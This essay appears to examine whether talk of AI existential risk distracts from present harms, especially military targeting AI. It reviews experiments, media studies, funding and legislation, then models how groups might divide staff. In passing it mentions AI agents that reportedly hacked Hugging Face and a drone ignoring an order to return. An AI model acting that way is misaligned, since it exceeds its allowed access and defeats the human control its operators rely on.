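Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

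The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ only in content. One group read five items about existential risks, a second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes (Studies 1 and 3), how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened (Studies 2 and 3).

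The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-values account for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
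| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In Study 3, participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

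In Study 2, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points, which could be a sign that attention to one risk takes from another. The adjusted p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but such a narrow miss is a weak reason to dismiss the result. A better reason for doubt is that Study 3, which was larger, found a slight rise. The 95 per cent range in Study 3, estimated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so it excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2.

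However, Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly. It had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. If the headlines distracted only British readers, Study 3 could not have detected this effect. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone could check for it by analysing the two countries in Study 2 separately.

The present harms that the article names include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not military uses. People might react differently to wrongful strikes than to these harms. A story about machines wiping out humanity could remind readers of autonomous weapons and make them more worried, or it could make an outdated target file in Iran seem dull by comparison.

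The experiments also compared reading about extinction with reading nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a strike, and the reader never hears about the strike. Five headlines in a survey cannot reproduce that, or the effect of seeing such stories every week for a year. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

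The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once said, according to Techdirt, that people had "strategically deployed" such risks "to divert attention from present harms". When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought the distraction had not occurred among the coalitions that influence policy, where the AI safety and AI ethics camps seemed to him to benefit from each other despite their reluctance to work together.

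### Moving people to act

Concern does little for a campaign unless people act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, asking which ones would do most to get them to act, for example by adding their name to a petition or writing to their representative. The 18 messages included three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least persuasive of four randomly selected messages.

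Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mainly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall. The abstract says it was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Autonomous weapons and targeting software were not among the themes, and weapons of mass destruction are a poor substitute. The closest evidence comes from the same campaigners' separate survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In one group that they consider easy to mobilise, mostly affluent and socially progressive people who vote and sign petitions, 57 per cent expressed concern about AI making decisions in warfare.

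The message test ranked themes against each other, so one had to come last even if all 18 messages worked. It also relied on what people said they would do. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can distort a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist.

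Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on present harms to reduce catastrophic risks. They hope that anger over children harmed by chatbots will lead to independent audits, liability rules and testing before release, which could later apply to more dangerous systems. If this worked, attention to a present harm would help work on catastrophic risks, which critics accuse of distracting from present harms. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that politicians might stop at parental controls. A law on chatbots for children also wouldn't cover Maven unless lawmakers extended it to the Pentagon.

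### Press coverage and searches

Existential risk takes up less of the news than the accusation suggests. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 per cent covered social harms such as job losses and political deception, 33 per cent covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and 7 per cent covered existential risks. An article could count in more than one category. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on a present harm, the replacements would make up about one article in 14.

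These figures cannot show whether stories about existential risk crowded out reporting on Lavender or Maven, because military AI was not one of the six categories the researchers reported. Some stories about war counted as existential risk, since that category included losing control of AI in ways that lead to war or the use of nuclear weapons. The figures also do not measure how prominent each story was, and they leave out most articles behind paywalls. The language model used to sort the harms put about 15 per cent of a test sample in a clearly wrong category.

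*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the language of warning in media coverage of AI grew to as much as three times its previous share after ChatGPT's release. References to "AI risks" without naming a particular one also became more common. Such vague warnings could crowd out both reporting on a wrongful strike and a careful account of loss of control.

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, an early attempt to test the accusation with data. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people worried about existential risk. He looked at what happened after that spring, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a joint statement on extinction put existential risk in the news. Prominent critics of AI's present harms seemed to gain Twitter followers faster than before.

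He also used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in searches for lethal autonomous weapons. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.30, so the data are consistent with a small decrease, a small increase or no effect. Copyright showed the clearest sign of distraction, with an estimate of −0.3. The estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, and its interval excluded zero.

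Grunewald writes that interest in autonomous weapons had been increasing since the spring, but his table shows it half a standard deviation lower after existential risk became prominent than in the months before. Both could be true if searches fell sharply and then partly recovered. But he used the increase as evidence that existential risk had not distracted people from autonomous weapons, and his table supports that less than his text suggests.

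The estimates also assume that nothing except general interest in AI drives searches for both topics. War is an obvious problem for this assumption, because battlefield news can prompt searches about autonomous weapons regardless of what AI researchers are saying about extinction. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after the data began. Grunewald calls the search evidence weak.

### Money

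The grants he found were more encouraging. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $570,000 over five years, or roughly $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the burst of publicity about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or roughly $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

This does not show what the foundations would have given otherwise. They can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on the August grants before the spring. Humanity AI's later promise of $500 million suggests that funding did not stop soon afterward, but none of these figures is specific to military AI.

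AI safety may compete for funding more with work on military AI than with work on discrimination. The Ford Foundation mainly supports social justice, whereas Founders Pledge and Longview have supported work on military AI while also advising donors on loss of control. If such a donor has a fixed budget for the year, giving another million dollars to AI safety leaves less for talks on drones. However, many of these donors became interested in military AI because they feared a global catastrophe. Without that fear, some of their money might have gone to malaria nets, and military AI would have received nothing from them.

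A funder's records would be better evidence than either argument. They could show whether the funder had rejected projects on military AI that it once would have approved, and where the money went instead. Comparing total grants before and after 2023 is not enough, because a field can receive more money even as its share of a growing budget shrinks.

### Legislators' time

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, offer newer evidence on what governments discuss. They used a language model to classify 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposed and enacted laws.

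| Subject | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 282 |
| Privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |

Loss of control has not taken over the federal agenda, since discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents. National security appears in most of the documents, but a mention of it can support buying more military AI as easily as restricting it. Campaigners may find it easier to get Congress to think about military AI than about the people the software might harm.

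Counting documents is a crude way to measure how much time lawmakers spend on a subject. A bill they debate for a year counts the same as one they drop within a week. The figures also combine six years, so they cannot show whether attention to one subject rose as attention to another fell.

State laws give some evidence that legislators can address catastrophic AI risks and more immediate harms at the same time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models but signed others on deepfakes. California has since enacted a law to oversee the most powerful models, as have New York and Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators introduced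 in 2026. State laws are weaker evidence about military AI, because state legislatures don't control how the Pentagon chooses targets.

In Congress, the armed services committees draft the annual defence bill, which is the most likely place for rules on targeting software. A hearing on superintelligence in another committee doesn't have to take up their time. The two issues compete more directly for the attention of party leaders, who decide which bills get a vote, and of the few congressional staff who understand AI.

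The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. By Grunewald's count, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. This division of work is reasonable if those processes are making progress. For autonomous weapons, the existing process was the Geneva talks.

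### From attitudes to staff and budgets

An advocate can fairly tell colleagues that a story about extinction probably will not make the public stop caring about bias or job losses, but that nobody has shown whether the same is true of concern about military AI. That is a good reason not to attack people who work on loss of control just for speaking about it. An organisation that takes on loss of control may still have to give up some of its other work.

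Suppose a human rights group has ten researchers and moves two from investigating air strikes to studying superintelligence. It will investigate fewer strikes, even if its staff and supporters care about civilian deaths as much as ever. If the new subject attracts a donor who pays for two more researchers, the group need not lose any investigations. An attitude survey would give the same result in both cases.

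Institutions can also change what counts as relevant work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if people define AI safety as preventing only future catastrophes, funders will automatically give lower priority to projects on present harms, and governments will not consult experts on those harms. This could happen without anyone becoming less concerned about the victims. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals, which does not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

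Anyone who suspects that an organisation has sacrificed military work should ask how many people did that work before and after the change, what they stopped doing, and whether the new money could have paid for military work. A complaint about distraction is a guess until the critic has those answers, which could identify an investigation that never happened.

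## Dividing limited time and money

A group has to choose among the projects it could start with its current staff and money, so comparing causes does not settle what it should work on. It may conclude that loss of control over AI is the greater danger and still employ ten people whose main skill is investigating air strikes.

An organisation could go about it like this:

1. List projects, each with a cost, a person who could do it and a decision it is meant to change. "Military AI" is a cause. "Draft a record-keeping clause for next year's defence bill" is a project.
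2. Estimate what one more person or grant would add to each project, given what others are already doing.
3. Lower the estimate if the staff lack the skills, or if the people they need to persuade have little reason to trust them.
4. Look for projects that would help with more than one AI risk, and count both benefits.
5. Decide how much weight to give each set of values that members hold, and divide the staff accordingly.
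6. Write down a review date and a result that would make the group move people.

A donor can follow the same steps but also has to consider what other donors would fund. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025 and expects to grow. If Coefficient would have paid for a project anyway, a smaller donor who pays for it is in effect funding whatever Coefficient does with the money it saves. The donor can easily check for this by asking the group running the project what it would cut without the gift.

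Most people have one job and cannot split it between causes. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* suggests asking a hiring manager what annual donation would be worth as much to the organisation as the applicant's work. If a software engineer could donate $40,000 a year, and a group that investigates military strikes would rather have the engineer than $100,000 a year, the engineer should probably apply for the job.

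### What one more person adds

The second step depends on marginal value, the value of the next unit of effort. *Effective Altruism Concepts*, a glossary, gives the example of a field in which 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value and a newcomer would produce 5. The field's average would stay close to 10, but the newcomer should compare the 5 units they would add with what they could produce elsewhere. The next person usually adds less because earlier ones took the best opportunities. *Room for more funding* makes the same point about donations, that an organisation's average past results overstate what it will do with extra money.

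The main objection to assuming diminishing returns is that value often comes in steps. An investigation with enough money for satellite images but not for an interpreter may produce nothing, so the last few thousand dollars can matter more than all the money before them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes between modelling extra money as a curve of returns and modelling it as a gap that donors fill. A small group should ask which model fits its project before assuming that another grant will achieve less than the last.

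Skills complicate the estimate, because the best job for one person depends on who else is available. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with Carlie, who would add 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave, who would add 1 or 4. Both should do outreach if there is room. But if each job has room for only one person, Dave should do research, even though Carlie would be better at it and he would be better at outreach. That gives 8 units in total, whereas swapping the jobs gives 6. Research is Dave's comparative advantage, the job in which he does the most good once the two coordinate.

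This works only if people respond to each other's choices. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie should do research and add 2 units, because a second person in outreach would add nothing. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* argues that the theory misleads people more often than it helps. The theory is probably most useful inside one organisation or a close coalition, where people can agree on who does what.

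Credibility, like skill, affects which group is best suited to a task. The ICRC could lose its access to armies if it publicly accused a commander. Airwars has less access to lose, so it is better placed to publish the accusation.

### When members disagree about what matters

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains how the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, dealt with such disagreements. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about values, facts and methods that favours one kind of giving. The foundation put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

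One of Karnofsky's arguments for splitting money among worldviews rests on diminishing returns. He guessed that in a field like AI risk, at the scale of a large foundation, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the money would do 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any other. Spending everything on the best one would do 10 units of good, while an even split would do 14. The argument fails if one worldview is hundreds of times better than the rest. Karnofsky also did not think diversification made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

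Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current version of the policy, relies more on the claim that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. It names four worldviews but gives no precise formula for dividing money among them.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to giving each cause the same amount every year. For example, moving $100,000 from safety research to strike investigations in 2027 might gain four investigations and lose one experiment, while moving the same amount the other way in 2028 might gain four experiments and lose one investigation. A funder that made neither move would end up with three fewer of each than a funder that made both. Sempere would rather estimate the causes' relative value, but accepts that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

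A moral parliament lets the two sides trade. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the decision-maker never has to act on an unlucky draw.

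The parliament can contradict itself, though. Suppose three equal groups of delegates rank three projects as follows:

- strikes, treaty, safety research
- treaty, safety research, strikes
- safety research, strikes, treaty

Two thirds prefer strikes to the treaty, two thirds prefer the treaty to safety research, and two thirds prefer safety research to strikes, so the result depends on which pair comes to a vote. Making many decisions together allows more bargaining and leads to fewer contradictions, but Newberry and Ord accept that deciding everything at once would be intractably complex, and they leave many of the parliament's rules open. An annual budget for ten people is small enough to settle in one meeting, which avoids the worst of these problems.

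### Ten staff and four projects

The numbers in this example are invented. An organisation with ten staff could help governments draft text for the 2027 treaty talks, document strikes, press companies to change the terms on which they sell AI to armies, or research loss-of-control risk. Some of its board members care most about the people military AI is harming now, and others about preventing a global catastrophe.

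| Project | Chance that the first person makes a difference this year | Value of that difference to members focused on present victims | Value to members focused on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty drafting | 12% | 200 | 100 |
| Documenting strikes | 50% | 80 | 10 |
| Company policy | 20% | 90 | 100 |
| Loss-of-control research | 2% | 200 | 3,000 |

Each group scores in its own units, so points in the two columns are not comparable. Multiplying the chance by the value gives the points that the first person on a project adds. For documenting strikes, that is 40 points for the first group and 5 for the second. To allow for diminishing returns, we assume that the second person adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on. The organisation then places people one at a time, each where they would add most.

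| Values and assumptions | Treaty | Strikes | Companies | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present victims | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Present victims, treaty chance cut to 3% | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Catastrophe, treaty chance cut to 3% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The last two rows show what might happen if Russia announced that it would block any binding text. Under the first set of values, two of the three drafters would move, one to strikes and one to company policy. At least two people work on company policy in every row, although neither group ranks it first.

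Lowering the estimate for loss-of-control research has a much larger effect. If the research has a 0.2 per cent chance of making a difference instead of 2 per cent, and the treaty's chance is still 12 per cent, members focused on catastrophe would put only one person on the research, five on companies, three on the treaty and one on strikes. The split would be the same if 2 per cent were right for specialists but this organisation's staff, hired to investigate air strikes, would do the research a tenth as well. Published forecasts of loss of control differ by far more than a factor of ten, so the seven researchers in the second row depend on a number the board can hardly know.

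If the board gave each group of members five staff and they chose separately, the first group would put three people on strikes, one on the treaty and one on companies. The second would put four on loss of control and one on companies. Bargaining could improve on this. If the third strike investigator moved to treaty drafting, the first group would lose 1.3 points and the second would gain 4.3. In return, the second group could, for example, offer a few weeks of its researchers' time to help investigators analyse targeting software.

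The rule for diminishing returns is as arbitrary as the scores. If extra people added less than the rule implies, the board should spread its staff more evenly. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes members write down the numbers they disagree about.

### Four projects for both camps

A project that serves two causes is attractive only if both would accept the same version of it.

Humanitarian advocates and people focused on other AI risks both want humans to control nuclear launches. In 1983 a Soviet warning system told Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and correctly judged it a false alarm. In Rodriguez's interview, Paul Scharre asks what an AI system would have done in Petrov's place. Most nuclear states have already said that humans will decide on any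 launch, so another declaration would add little. Advocates would do better to persuade governments to show their officers which parts of a warning came from AI and give them a separate sensor to check it against. Humanitarian groups could support this publicly and leave the technical work to nuclear specialists.

Incident reporting would give both humanitarian investigators and loss-of-control researchers records they lack. Investigators need names, places and evidence for compensation, while loss-of-control researchers also want records of near misses, such as a drone that ignored an order to return. People are more willing to report their own mistakes when nobody can use the report to punish them, which is why aviation has confidential reporting schemes. But bereaved families may want those responsible to be punished, so states could keep reports of technical faults confidential and publish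 a separate record of every strike that killed civilians.

A single independent laboratory could test both whether a targeting tool mistakes farmers for fighters and whether it stops when told to. Building that expertise takes years. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that after AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a group Coefficient had helped start. Few outside groups, if any, appear to have similar access to an army's targeting software. But an army may use a tool more widely once it has passed a test, so the testers should publish the conditions in which it failed.

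*Company limits on use* may suit a small organisation best, because a single contract can require logs, outside tests and a reliable way to switch the system off. A loss-of-control group might be satisfied with a limit on autonomy like Anthropic's, which did not restrict Maven, so partners should agree on the clause's wording before they approach the company together.

### Working with armies

The camps' aims conflict most sharply over cooperation with armed forces. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* advises starting with the states most likely to use these systems. A group that follows this advice has to work with officers and sometimes help make their systems more reliable.

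A loss-of-control researcher can regard a more secure, more predictable targeting system as clear progress, while a humanitarian campaigner may worry that it lets an army strike more targets, and both may be right. Cooperation with militaries can also damage investigations, since survivors have little reason to trust an organisation that advises the army that bombed them.

The two sides may also differ about secrecy. Researchers who fear that an enemy or a criminal group could steal a powerful model will want to keep its details confidential, whereas investigators need disclosure to find out why a strike went wrong. It is often best for separate organisations to do the two jobs. An organisation that does both should decide in advance what work it will refuse. For example, it might agree to test an army's software and publish the results, but not to improve the software.

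### Signs that a budget has gone wrong

Publicity is easy to mistake for progress. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists a 281 per cent rise in the campaign's Instagram reach during its autumn push, 116,000 viewers on TikTok, and 132 parliamentarians who have signed a pledge to press their governments for a treaty. The pledges are closer to a political result, but none of these figures shows that a government changed its position. The campaign's research team tracks the positions of all 193 UN members, so it could report how many had changed position and whether the campaign had contacted them beforehand.

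Other organisations do not need to build a second monitor of that kind. Duplication does more damage in investigations. Two groups that interview the same survivors separately may distress them twice and collect conflicting statements that an army's lawyers can exploit. If a group first learns of a rival's investigation from a press release, it has probably already duplicated some of the work.

An organisation can check whether its plan depends too heavily on the Geneva talks by asking what work would still be useful if Russia refused everything. Draft treaty text would still be useful, because supporters could take it to the General Assembly or a separate conference. Sending another delegation without text would produce much less that they could use elsewhere.

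A group will find it harder to notice that it has moved into unfamiliar work. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. A human rights group that hires a single loss-of-control researcher has the full-time person but perhaps nobody who can spot their mistakes. If specialists elsewhere haven't used the researcher's work after a year or two, the group would probably do better to fund someone else's.

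Organisations tend to explain away such signs unless they have set a date to review them. They could review treaty work after the 2027 sessions and again at the end of 2028, when the draft is due; company work whenever a contract is up for renewal; and strike documentation when the Pentagon releases its Minab review. They should also say beforehand what would count as failure. An organisation with three drafters, for instance, might decide to move two of them to other work if no government has used their text by December 2027.

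### One issue or several

The Future of Life Institute works on several AI risks, while Stop Killer Robots campaigns only on autonomous weapons. The institute's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. Stop Killer Robots gave its members $232,280 in small grants in the year to March 2025, for projects in about 25 countries and some regional and thematic work. The institute's marketing and communications cost about 25 times as much as those grants.

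Because the institute works on several risks, it can move money between them as they change. But its accounts do not divide spending by risk, so a donor who cares about the victims of drone strikes cannot tell from them how much of a gift would go to work on military AI. The institute also got 99 per cent of its revenue from one donor and ended the year with net assets equal to about five weeks of spending. If that donor stopped giving, all of the institute's causes could lose money at once.

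Stop Killer Robots has spent years building contacts that a newcomer would struggle to match. In April 2024 it supported the first African intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons, in Freetown, where West African states called for a binding treaty. That August it sponsored nine campaigners from eight countries to attend the Geneva talks. Its 274 member organisations, in 71 countries, can approach their own governments. But its focus on a treaty would make it hard to change course if the talks fail, and the treaty it wants would probably not cover Maven.

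A specialised campaign can draw on organisations that work on many issues. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch sit on the nine-member steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, so they share the campaign's specialist staff while continuing their other work.

A donor who can follow both fields will usually do better with two grants to specialised organisations than with one to a mixed organisation, because the donor can see what each grant achieved and change the split. A mixed organisation is more useful for work such as independent testing, where separate groups would have to negotiate what to test and what to publish.
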